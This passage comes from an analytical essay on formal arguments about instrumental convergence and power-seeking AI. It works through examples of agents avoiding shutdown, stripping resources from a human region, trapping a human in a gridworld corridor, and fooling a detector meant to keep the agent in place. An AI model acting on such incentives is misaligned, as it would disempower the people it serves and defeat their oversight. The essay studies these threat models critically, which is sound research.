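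Some people have replied that power would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. That seems only half right, because how much an agent minds spending an hour depends on its desires, but whether the task takes an hour or a second depends on its abilities and surroundings. Greater ability can reduce the time or energy an attempt requires, but the agent may still object to the attempt itself.

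How much power agents seek also matters. Thorstad points out that an agent may value keeping its options open, and sometimes act on this, without valuing it enough to cause a catastrophe. To support a conclusion about catastrophe, an argument has to show that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Sharadin also asks what it means for an action to promote a goal, and favours defining this relative to a named alternative action. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, the action has to be compared with something. Comparing it with doing nothing fails when doing nothing is the best course. Comparing it with what the agent would otherwise do fails when that alternative is just as good. For example, if writing to either the chair or the dean would secure someone a job, writing to the chair surely promotes the goal, even if that person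 would otherwise have written to the dean.

On this account, acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but an agent will seldom face only those two options. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would be more worrying, but for many goals it makes no difference. A person who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Even for an open-ended goal such as calculating pi, where more resources would always be useful, trying to get an extreme amount can fail in ways that a modest attempt would not. (On another account, an action promotes a goal by making the world resemble it more closely, and piling up resources does not usually do that by itself.)

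A defender of convergence could reply that having a million dollars makes getting the gum very slightly more likely, since the nearest shop might be shut. Sharadin thinks such reasons are probably very weak, and a small cost would outweigh them. Tarsney's definitions avoid the problem of choosing an alternative because they always compare two specified positions, but they don't specify which pairs of positions real agents will face.

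### Near-absolute power

Tarsney argues that prediction becomes easier again when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goal, an agent does at least as well with absolute power as in any other position, including one with the veto or the boost, so the conflict between those two disappears.

It also justifies larger risks. Suppose an agent faces three equally likely outcomes and can try to gain more control, but failure guarantees its worst outcome. The table gives the largest risk of failure the agent would accept, first for the ability to raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and then for absolute power.

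| Utilities of the three outcomes | Value of even odds | Risk accepted for the limited gain | Risk accepted for absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/3 |

Suppose now that failure leads to one particular outcome, C, which is good under some goals but not others. An agent with any goal that isn't indifferent among the three outcomes will try for absolute power if the risk is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3, trying is still better under at least two thirds of the goals in every orbit. Above 2/3, the result depends on the orbit. Trying is worse under two of the three hard-to-please goals, but better under two of the three easily pleased goals because they value C at 1. For the limited gain, the thresholds are 1/9 and 1/3, so the incentive weakens at much lower risks than it does for absolute power.

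Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but Tarsney points out that expected utility varies continuously with the available lotteries, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive as absolute power. This depends on how finely outcomes are described. If an outcome's description includes how the agent brought it about, an agent that seizes control can no longer obtain any outcome in which it never seized control.

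An agent might also be averse to seeking power in itself, however useful power would be. Tarsney accepts that this would rule out absolute convergence. He suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, an intrinsic aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an intrinsic attraction to it, so a majority of agents could still favour seeking power. But if developers train an agent to avoid seeking power, we have reason to think aversion is more likely than attraction.

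Seeking power is also less attractive to an agent whose prospects are already good. An agent that expects 0.95 out of a possible 1 without seeking power would accept less than a 5% risk of its worst outcome, even to gain absolute power. The costs of the attempt lower the acceptable risk further. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict relatively little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to absolute power and trying for more is very risky. In such a world, how much power an agent can hope for depends partly on how much other agents have and whether they will resist.

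## Adding resources to take and other agents to take them from

The fork has no resources for a surviving agent to take and no other agents to take them from. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results to suggest that the best course for a far-sighted agent will usually be to gain power by gathering resources at other agents' expense. They do not prove this, and Thorstad points out that they give no extended argument for it.

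Suppose an agent can either shut down or survive, and if it survives, it can either leave people in charge of their own affairs or seize control from them. Shutdown is one ending. Four other endings require people's willing help, so the agent can reach them only by leaving people in charge, and two more require seizing control. If all seven endings have different rewards, survival is best for 6/7 of the ways to permute those rewards among the endings, leaving people in charge for 4/7 and seizing control for 2/7. If instead two endings require willing help and four require seizing control, survival is still best for 6/7, but seizing control is best for 4/7 and leaving people in charge for 2/7. The majority against shutdown is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether seizing control is best more often than leaving people in charge.

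Thorstad argues that resistance to shutdown would stop people from simply switching off an agent that was already pursuing something catastrophic, but that it gives no reason to think the agent would pursue such a thing in the first place. He also cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

### A world divided into regions

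*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes an environment that contains resources. The world is divided into a finite number of regions. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each one from those its resources there allow. An action changes the state of its own region and may use up resources or yield new ones, which the agent can spend in any region on the next step. The environment is deterministic. The agent chooses a strategy that maximizes the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

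Suppose people live in region H, and the agent is indifferent to H, meaning that it gives every state of H the same value. It then has no reason to act in H except to gain resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for H a "cheap lunch" if every step returns all the resources it uses and at least one step yields something new. They prove three theorems:

- If a cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves spare, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from H.
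- If the resources from a cheap lunch also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with nothing from H, then every optimal strategy takes resources from H.
- The second result still holds for an agent that cares about H, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference that H's state could make to the agent.

The proofs replace any strategy that gets nothing from H with one that uses the cheap lunch. H contributes the same value as before, and the other regions contribute more, so the original strategy was not optimal.

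These theorems apply to every goal that meets their conditions, but they do not establish how many goals do. Their conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because "takes resources" means only that at least one action in H yields something new, such as a single fallen branch.

The Bit Universe example gives the more drastic result. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

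Suppose a world has two regions of three bits each. H starts as 0, 1, 0, and the agent's own region, P, starts as 0, 0, 0. The agent starts with no energy, and its score is the number of 1s in P. If it leaves H alone, it can burn one bit in P to switch on another, but the third stays at 0, so it scores 1. If it burns all three bits in H, it can switch on all three in P and score 3. No strategy that spares any part of H does as well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show more generally that if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as H has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of H's bits, or all but one.

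That condition ensures that the agent always has something left to spend energy on. If P had started as 1, 1, 0, one unit of energy would have given the agent everything it wanted, and burning the other two bits in H would have gained it nothing.

### When taking costs more than it yields

Suppose burning a bit in H uses two units of energy and returns one. The agent now loses energy on every bit it burns there, so it leaves H alone and scores 1. This change removes the incentive to burn bits in H for every goal that concerns only P.

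Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that the real world is like this. They argue that abundant resources elsewhere would not be enough to make powerful machines ignore us, as some critics had claimed, because an agent can mine the asteroids and strip the Earth as well. Its incentive to strip the Earth depends on whether it would gain more resources than it used to collect them. They estimate that each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million more in living matter, and note that humans already extract a surplus from the biosphere.

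The reply depends on the agent acting in every region at every step, so that working in H never delays its work in P. Suppose instead that it can act in only one region at a time. With two steps, it can burn a bit in H and then switch on a bit in P, or burn one bit in P and then switch on another. Both score 1, so taking from H offers no advantage. With four steps, taking from H is strictly better again. A deadline can therefore protect H even when extraction yields a surplus, but only if the deadline is tight.

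(The formal definition of a cheap lunch is also narrower than the authors' own illustration of it. They mention solar panels, which cost energy to make and pay it back later. But the definition requires each step to return what it uses, so the theorems do not cover an investment of this kind, although an optimal agent would often make it.)

### When the agent cares about the region

Giving the agent some concern for H does not necessarily protect H. If a 1 in H is worth half as much to the agent as a 1 in P, the agent still burns all of H, because scoring 3 in P beats every alternative. If a 1 in H is worth twice as much as a 1 in P, the agent burns two bits in P and uses the energy to turn H into 1, 1, 1. In both cases, people who wanted H to stay at 0, 1, 0 do not get what they wanted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent never leaves H alone, whatever weights it has.

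This conclusion depends on which goals the example allows. Every goal in the Bit Universe rewards 1s, so none rewards leaving a mixed region as it is. The general model does allow such goals. For example, an agent could assign a value of *c* to H ending as exactly 0, 1, 0, and no value to any other state of H. Leaving H alone would then be worth 1 + *c*, and stripping it would be worth 3. The incentive to strip H therefore disappears if *c* is greater than 2, which is also the threshold in the third theorem.

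Thorstad objects that designers have to set the agent's weights and could simply give the human region a large one. The agent would then move resources into that region, which he does not think is obviously bad. The example of 1, 1, 1 suggests that a large weight is not enough, because an agent that puts it on the wrong feature of H also destroys what people wanted. But Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show how hard it is to choose the right feature. Benson-Tilsen and Soares separately assume that human preferences are complicated and unrelated to the agent's. Thorstad also lists ways to make an agent less willing to sacrifice one region for another, including limits on how much utility it can gain, aversion to risk, and a penalty on acts that people would probably judge catastrophic.

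We can also count goals in this setting, as in the theorems in earlier sections. Suppose H ends up either intact or stripped, and one of these is worth 1 to the agent and the other 0. P has three possible states, worth 0, 1 and 2 in some order. The agent can always keep P's present state, but it needs resources from H to reach the other two. This gives 12 possible goals. Stripping H is better under eight of them, leaving it intact is better under two, and the options tie under the remaining two. If the better state of H is worth 5 instead of 1, stripping H is better under six goals and leaving it intact is better under the other six.

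A clear majority of goals favour taking resources when the agent cares little about H, but that majority disappears when it cares a lot. There is never a majority for leaving H intact, because half of these goals prefer H stripped. Of the six goals that prefer H intact, two favour stripping it and two oppose it when the stakes are 1, and all six oppose it when the stakes are 5.

### Retaliation and trade

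Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent other agents only as part of a region's dynamics, and they assume the agent can predict how those others will respond. Under these conditions, they find that the agent trades as long as trade brings in more resources than force does. They accept other writers' claim that cooperation is itself a convergent goal, but only where the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

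Suppose that if the agent strips H, the people there try to wreck P and succeed with probability *q*. Stripping H is then worth 3(1 − *q*) and leaving it alone is worth 1, so the agent leaves H alone if *q* is above 2/3. Now suppose people also offer the agent one unit of energy for a service that doesn't lower its score. The agent can then score 2 without stripping H, so it leaves H alone if *q* is above 1/3. Trade therefore halves the risk needed to deter the agent. But if the agent grows strong enough that *q* is close to zero, it strips H despite the offer.

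Retaliation works here because people hold back when the agent does. If they attacked P with the same chance of success whatever the agent did, then for every *q* below 1, stripping H would be worth three times as much as leaving it alone. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar problem in a game where people either trust an AI or try to preempt it, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI has less to gain from confrontation than from peace, there are two equilibria, one peaceful and one in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. If the AI has more to gain from confrontation, the only equilibrium is conflict. According to the paper, expecting a human attack could itself make confrontation more attractive to the AI.

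People can also change how much there is to take. In a one-shot game from *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), they choose between producing a lot of zinc for trade and producing just enough to live on. A superintelligence then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them. If they have produced for trade, it always steals. If they have produced only for subsistence, it gains less from stealing than from ignoring them, and most from trading. The trade takes place in two stages, with a debt to settle in the second. So even an extremely strong agent that will never meet these people again may prefer trade to theft. However, this result requires that producing so little leaves nothing worth stealing. That can be true of zinc, which people can choose not to produce, but not of the sunlight and living matter in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's estimate.

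People can end up with less than they had even if nobody fights. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models humans and AI systems as two parties to a bargain, each of which may lose something if talks fail. The relationship is mutualistic if both do better than they would have without each other. Suppose people would have 6 on their own, the AI would have 4, and together they could share 12. If neither side would lose anything when talks fail, an equal split of the gain gives people 7 and the AI 5. If people would lose half of what they have and the AI nothing, people bargain from 3 instead of 6. An equal split of the gain then gives people 5.5 and the AI 6.5, which leaves people worse off than if the AI had never existed.

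### Whether one agent's power is another's loss

In all these cases the agent takes something that other people can no longer use, but an agent can gain power in the theorems' sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each member can bring about any outcome with certainty, so everyone has absolute power at once. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, and he calls for formal work on when this makes disempowering others a convergent goal.

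Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* had already extended POWER to several players, as part of a project that Turner supervised. Each player draws a goal from a distribution that everyone knows, and then all the players act at the same time. A player's POWER is the best expected reward it could get, averaged over its possible goals, with the other players' strategies held fixed. By this definition, the deferential diners all have as much POWER as possible.

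Stavrianos's main result is about constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total. In these games, the players' POWER always adds up to at least the total reward, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already responding as well as possible to the others. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The first gets 1 if the sides match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. If both always show heads, the first player wins every time, but the second could win every time by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and their total POWER is 2. If both choose at random with even odds, neither can expect more than 1/2 whatever it does, so their total POWER is 1.

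Power thus becomes scarcer as the players improve. A player who stops making mistakes does not raise its own POWER, but its opponents can no longer exploit those mistakes. One commenter found this obvious, but Turner replied that it had surprised him, because he had first expected total POWER to be constant however well the players played. He also noted that the definition does not capture power gained by changing what another player will do, because it holds the other player's strategy fixed. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver can gain this kind of power by visibly tearing off the steering wheel.

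In a constant-sum game, the players' interests are completely opposed. At the other extreme, all the players receive the same reward, but they can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two drivers each get 2 if both keep left, 1 if both keep right and 0 otherwise. If both keep right, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1 although 2 is possible. Stavrianos suspected that players who share a reward each have as much POWER as they could have in the best case, but the example shows that this isn't true of every set of strategies.

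*Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, a follow-up to the project, hypothesizes a general link between how well agents' goals agree and how scarce power is, with these two extremes as limiting cases. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that agents' objectives are seldom identical or completely opposed, so most real cases lie in between.

### Experiments with two agents on a grid

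Harris and Suo (2022) simulated the middle of this range in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*. A game can have many equilibria, which would leave each agent's POWER ambiguous, so they fixed the order in which the agents learn instead. A "human" agent first learns the best policy for each of many goals while an "AI" agent moves at random. The human's policies then stay frozen while the AI learns the best response to them. Each agent's POWER is the value it can expect from a given position, averaged over pairs of goals.

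Harris and Suo then asked whether positions that are good for one agent are also good for the other. On a grid of nine cells, they varied the correlation between the two agents' rewards:

- With identical rewards, the agents' POWER was perfectly correlated. The human even had slightly more POWER with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner than the other way round, because the AI used its freedom of movement for their shared goal.
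- With independent rewards, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5. The human had less POWER when the AI had more options.
- The correlation between their POWER reached zero only when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. This threshold depends on how the experimenters mixed identical and independent goals.

Harris described the results as "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". He and Suo call the second result instrumental misalignment by default, meaning that unrelated goals are enough to make the agents disagree about which positions are valuable.

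The next experiment used a maze of 31 cells, kept the agents' rewards independent, and added a rule that the two agents could not occupy the same cell. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The same physical change had opposite effects depending on how far ahead the agents planned. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so the rule gave them a shared reason to keep apart. The far-sighted AI gained the option of trapping the human in a dead-end corridor, and its POWER was highest in exactly the positions where it could do this. When Harris and Suo varied the discount rate, signs of this blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9.

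The corridor is a clear case of one agent gaining by restricting another. The results are harder to interpret when agents can share a cell, because they never get in each other's way. They compete anyway because each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so when the AI moves, the human faces a new and unrelated set of rewards. If each agent cared only about its own position, neither's POWER would depend on the other's position, and the correlation across all pairs of positions would be exactly zero. Agents that can pass through each other and have independent goals therefore become rivals only if each has preferences about the other's position.

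The set-up also favours the AI, since the human never adapts to it. As with a single agent, moving to a position with more POWER is not always optimal for most goals, so a negative correlation does not show that most AI agents would trap the human. Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on a few examples, not a systematic study.

An agent could also aim to increase other agents' power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure of human power for AI systems to increase, and cautiously suggests that this may be safer than having them maximise a utility function directly. With such a goal, taking control away from people would count as a loss in itself. But the measure has to cover everyone the agent affects. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes grid environments shared by a user, a bystander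 and an assistant whose only aim is to help the user. The assistant can reduce the bystander's influence over what happens next by helping the user, without seeking any power for itself.

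## Changing the goal format and the learning method in Montezuma's Revenge

Most agents in the preceding sections choose whatever is best under their goals. Trained systems often don't, so results about optimal choice might not apply to them. Turner and Tadepalli require only that a decision procedure be retargetable. They treat the procedure as a function that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome.

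Call the two sets A and B. In the Pac-Man scene with a ghost, a cherry and an apple, A contains death and B contains the two fruits. A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if one fixed permutation turns every parameter that makes A likelier into a parameter that makes B likelier. The n-fold version requires n permutations for each orbit, which must meet three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every parameter in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
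- All the resulting parameters belong to the set under consideration.
- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 then implies that at least n times as many parameters in every orbit favour B as favour A. The proof is a counting argument. Suppose n is 3 and 10 parameters in an orbit favour A. A permutation sends different parameters to different parameters, so each of the three permutations produces 10 different parameters that favour B. The last condition ensures that these three sets don't overlap, so at least 30 parameters in the orbit favour B.

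Without that last condition, the result can fail. Turner and Tadepalli describe a procedure whose goals give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three endings in some order. The procedure favours death when death, cherry and apple are worth 1, 3 and 2, or 2, 1 and 3, or 3, 2 and 1, and it favours survival under the other three orders, so the orbit splits evenly. Swapping death's reward with either the cherry's or the apple's always turns a goal that leads the procedure to favour death into one that leads it to favour survival. These six swaps don't create a two-to-one majority for survival because they produce only three different goals, each of them twice.

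### Choosers that do not maximise

An agent that maximises reward in the Pac-Man scene is 2-fold retargetable, so it survives under four of the six goals. The same is true of an agent that minimises reward, because the lowest reward also falls on a fruit in four of the six permutations.

A chooser that ignores its goal and picks one of the three endings at random survives with probability 2/3 under every goal. It counts as retargetable because the definition imposes a requirement only where a chooser favours death, and this one never does. A chooser that always walks into the ghost is not retargetable, since no permutation changes what it does. One that always avoids the ghost also ignores its goal, but it satisfies the definition. The word "retargetable" is therefore a little misleading, because the condition excludes choosers that prefer the smaller set of endings whatever their goal but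 allows others that ignore their goal.

The random chooser picks an ending at random and then finds its way there, rather than pressing buttons at random, which would probably get Pac-Man eaten early. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination instead of turning the steering wheel at random.

The parameter need not be a goal. Another of their choosers reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 for any of the other five numbers makes it survive, so five of the six parameter values lead to survival. The designer could have written the rule so that five of the numbers led to death, which would have reversed the majority without changing the ghost, the fruit or the maze.

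Satisficers are more interesting, because people have sometimes hoped that an agent content with "good enough" would be safer than one that wants the most. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, a satisficer picks at random among all the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the six Pac-Man goals divide as follows:

| Threshold | Survival likelier | Equally likely | Death likelier |
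|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 7, only the best ending qualifies, so the satisficer behaves like a maximiser. At 3, two endings qualify, and if death is one of them, the satisficer survives half the time. At 0, every ending qualifies and it chooses at random. Its chance of survival, averaged over the six goals, is 2/3 at all three thresholds, so lowering the threshold changes how the chance varies between goals but does not reduce the average.

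Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result behind this. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, and the relabelling leaves the full set of options unchanged, the n-to-one majority holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. This includes satisficers of this kind and agents that usually but not always choose the better option.

The theorem does not cover every agent that people would call a satisficer. Suppose the agent considers the endings in a fixed order, beginning with death, and takes the first one worth at least 3. It now dies under the four of the six goals in which death is worth 10 or 5, and survives under the other two. The majority has reversed because the choice depends on the order of search as well as on utility. A real agent that settles for the first or easiest adequate plan may resemble this one more than the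 one in the theorem, and it will shut down if shutting down is that plan.

### Choosing an action and choosing an outcome

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game in which the player crosses a temple full of traps, collects items and opens locked doors. The player starts on a platform above a ladder and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every first action except climbing down the ladder leads to death.

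One procedure assigns a reward to each action and takes the action with the highest reward. Five different rewards can be assigned to five actions in 120 ways. Climbing down gets the highest reward in 24 of these, and the player does something fatal in the other 96. Another procedure assigns rewards to the game's final state instead. If every death leads to the same final screen, and a player who climbs down can reach any of 99 others, then climbing down is best for 99% of the permutations.

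The environment is the same in both cases, but four fifths of the goals lead to death when goals are about actions, and nearly all lead to survival when goals are about outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli find retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice. That seems right, since someone who wants a room cleaned cares about the room, not which motor the robot turns on first.

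They also prove the four-to-one majority over actions for a simple learner. Over 100 trials, the learner usually repeats the action that has given the highest reward so far and sometimes explores another. It then settles on the action it rates highest. If it explores on a tenth of its trials, it has at least a 92% chance of settling on the best action, according to their bound. They treat this chance as close to 1 in the proof. With only 10 trials, the bound falls to 22%, which is too low to show that moving the highest reward to another action would move the learner's choice.

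### Rewards for screens and rewards for items

Turner and Tadepalli then ask whether the player leaves the first room. Suppose a goal can attach any reward to any screen, and the agent aims for the highest-reward screen it can reach at step 1,000. For illustration, suppose 250,500 screens can appear only if the player has left the room, and 1,000 others can appear if the player stays. We can swap those 1,000 with any of 250 separate batches of 1,000 from the larger group, so at least 250 times as many goals in each orbit favour leaving as favour staying.

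The proof covers a planner that knows every reachable screen and picks at random among the best ones. It takes the number of screens as given, though nobody has counted them. The claim that far more screens lie outside is semi-formal and rests on the extra rooms, scores and combinations of items that a player can see after leaving, but it is hard to doubt in this game. The bound is also cautious, because a player who leaves and comes back may end on a screen it could have reached without leaving, and the proof counts that screen as one reached by staying.

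A goal of this kind needs a separate number for every screen, and most such goals would look like random noise to a person. Designers usually reward a few features, so Turner and Tadepalli consider goals that give a fixed weight to each of four types of item (keys, swords, torches and amulets) and add up the weights of whatever the player holds at the end.

If the player stays in the first room, it can end with a key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can end with a sword alone, a torch alone or an amulet alone, among other possibilities. Suppose for now that it can hold only one item, and that a key is worth 5 and a sword 2, with the other items worth less. The player takes the key and stays. If we swap the weights of the key and the sword, it leaves to get the sword. Swapping the key's weight with the torch's or the amulet's also makes it leave. The key has the highest weight in 6 of the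 24 permutations, and an item outside the first room has it in the other 18. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for a planner, the majority for leaving is at least three to one. Changing the goal format in the same temple has reduced the guaranteed ratio from hundreds to three.

The argument for a learner is less formal. It assumes a learner that can explore three rooms beyond the first and end with one of four inventories: nothing, a key, a sword, or both. It then swaps the key and sword to show that the learner is retargetable. But if both items have positive weight, having both is worth more than having only the key, so a learner that can get both will leave the first room under all such weightings, not just most of them. The swap is unnecessary in this case.

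If every item has a negative weight, the best inventory is an empty one, which a learner can keep by standing still. Permuting negative weights only produces other negative weights, so the whole orbit favours staying. (The planner would still usually leave, because it picks at random among all the screens with an empty inventory, and most of those are outside.) Orbits with positive weights favour leaving, so whether the learner tends to leave across all possible weights is undetermined. Turner and Tadepalli avoid this problem by considering only positive weights, all different, for the learner. They also exclude a reward of zero for everything, since a learner that gets no signal tends to stay where it is and permuting zeros changes nothing.

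Rewarding features can strengthen a majority instead of weakening it. Turner gives the example of a small gridworld with two final states on the left, both marked with a triangle, and three on the right, marked with circles and stars. If each final state has its own reward, the best one is on the right for 3/5 of the permutations of those rewards. If the reward depends only on the shape, the best shape is on the right for 2/3 of the permutations of the three shape weights. The fraction rises because the two triangles now count as one option, as the states of Dreamland did when the agent valued them equally.

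A coarser goal format can also remove the majority, as it did in the fork when the agent valued A, B and C equally. If goals in *Montezuma's Revenge* could depend only on whether the player had left the first room, exactly half of the permutations would favour staying.

### Goals that designers would not set

These counts all require the permuted goals to belong to the set under consideration. In the Pac-Man scene, suppose that designers always make death worth at least 5. Four goals remain, two favouring death and two favouring survival. Theorem 3.6 no longer applies, because no single permutation turns both of the goals that favour death into permitted goals that favour survival. If designers instead always make death worth 0, two goals remain and both favour survival.

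Another of Turner's gridworlds shows the same problem with features. The agent starts at the centre of a map, and its reward is a weighted sum of its two coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). With weights of −1 and −2, the agent gets 3 at the far end on the left and at most −1 on the right. Swapping the weights still leaves the left better, even though the layout looks symmetrical.

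Rotating the map by 180 degrees swaps left and right, but it also changes the weights from −1 and −2 to 1 and 2. If designers might use weights of either sign, every goal that favours left has a partner that favours right, so neither side has a majority. If they use only negative weights, those partners are excluded and every goal favours left. The environment is symmetric in both cases, but the set of goals is symmetric only when both signs are allowed. Training can also restrict the set by ruling out goals that do not fit what the agent did.

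This is relevant to a common objection to the approach, that designers choose goals for a reason rather than drawing them from an orbit. Thorstad expects many of his criticisms of the original theorems to extend to Turner and Tadepalli's theorems.

Turner grants that most permutations of a realistic objective are implausible, because they reward some states highly and others poorly with no simple rule behind the difference. He responds by permuting the weights on features instead. Someone who can reward an agent in *Minecraft* for storing iron and coal can just as easily swap the two weights, and neither version looks arbitrary. He thinks that our ways of specifying objectives are expressive enough to allow the necessary permutations in the situations that matter. This is his judgement about how people design objectives, and no theorem supports it.

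The reply works well for features that designers regard as interchangeable, such as iron and coal, but less well for a feature added to prevent the behaviour in question. Suppose a designer gives a weight of 2 to a key, 5 to a sword and 10 to staying in the first room when told to. Staying with the key is worth 12, and leaving to get both items is worth 7. If we swap the weights for the sword and for staying, leaving is worth 12 and staying with the key is worth 7. A designer who chose the largest weight to keep the agent in the room would not have chosen the swapped weights, however simple they are to write down.

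Turner considers a similar case, in which an objective gives zero whenever a green pixel appears, and the pixel appears exactly when the agent has sought power. Knowing that the objective has this form would be enough to rule out the usual conclusion. He regards relying on such knowledge as risky, because much of the difficulty of alignment is not knowing what a specified objective will lead to. In the room example, the designer has to detect reliably whether the agent stayed. If the agent can fool the detector, the weight of 10 gives it an incentive to do so.

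The objection matters little when every item has a positive weight and the player can carry a key and a sword together. All the goals a designer would plausibly set then already favour leaving, so predicting what the player will do doesn't require counting strange goals. The argument depends on the permutations only when plausible goals disagree, and in those cases it matters most whether designers would really be as likely to choose one goal as another.

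### Learners that cannot find the key

So far we have assumed that the learner can find what its goal rewards, which is a strong assumption in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps to the first reward: the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to a key. A deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action from the screen and explores by sometimes acting at random, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

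Turner and Tadepalli infer from such scores that DQN would stay in the first room under every goal in the item format. If it never picks up an item, it receives zero reward throughout training, whatever the weights. Its behaviour therefore cannot depend on the weights, and permuting them cannot make it leave. Optimal agents, by contrast, would leave under most of these goals.

The inference is mostly sound, but it rests on experiments with the game's ordinary reward, and it slightly overstates how confined DQN is. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reports that a DQN agent with no exploration bonus had seen two rooms after 50 million frames, while an agent with a bonus for unfamiliar situations had seen 15 of the 24. An agent that occasionally enters a second room during training could sometimes receive a reward placed there, even if it hasn't learned to go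 there.

Learners can now get out of the first room. Turner and Tadepalli cite Go-Explore as a strong explorer. This algorithm keeps a record of places it has found, returns to one and explores from there. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore scored high enough to expose a bug in which the game's counter overflows at 1 million. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports a mean score of 196,312 for policies trained without game-specific knowledge, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore under the same restriction.

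A learner must be able to find the rest of the temple to be retargeted towards it, but these scores do not show that the learners are retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, because they measure success at the game's own objective. Testing retargetability would require retraining the same algorithm with the weights exchanged and checking whether it ends up with a different item. Turner and Tadepalli say only that Go-Explore is "probably" good at exploring with rewards for items, and infer from this that it is highly retargetable.

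Details of the algorithms also affect whether death amounts to shutdown. *First return, then explore* describes a version of Go-Explore that learned to sacrifice lives, because the game has no penalty for losing one and dying can be a quick way past a hazard or back to the entrance of a room. Losing a life doesn't end the game while the player has others left. Another bug stopped a player on its last life from reaching the next level, so the researchers ended each episode at the first death, which also removed the benefit of dying.

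Mhammedi and Cohan's method builds avoidance of death into the search. It runs many copies of the game at once with mostly random actions. When a copy loses a life, the method replaces it with a duplicate of the highest-scoring surviving copy, breaking ties in favor of the one in the least familiar situation. A later stage trains a policy on the best routes, starting near the end of each and working backwards. If someone rewarded this system for dying, the search would discard the routes that earned the reward. The system would tend to stay alive while exploring under all goals, not just most of them, and this tendency would come from the search procedure rather than from the number of options in the game.

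### From better learners to power-seeking in the world

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable. In their example, if the agent gets a reward of 1 for the starting position and 0 for everything else, any reasonable learner will stand still. If the reward of 1 is moved to completing the game, a weak learner will behave as before, but a strong one will learn to finish. An algorithm that can be trained to pursue either goal is more useful than one that can't, so developers have a reason to build it.

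The link between ability and retargetability is plausible but not necessary. Turner gives the counterexample of a system that learns by imitating people. Such a system might become very capable, but it has no reward weights to exchange, and it is biased towards the behaviour in its examples. He suggests that this bias may be desirable, and that we may not want a way of directing AI systems that can produce every possible behaviour.

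The theorem also does not show that what holds for exactly optimal learners holds for nearly optimal ones. Turner and Tadepalli expect that, under fairly mild conditions, a procedure that approaches one with a majority for B as it runs for longer will show that majority after some finite time. They do not prove this, and ties are one obstacle. If the limiting procedure is indifferent between staying and leaving under most goals, a learner with a slight, shrinking bias towards staying will favour staying under those goals at every finite time.

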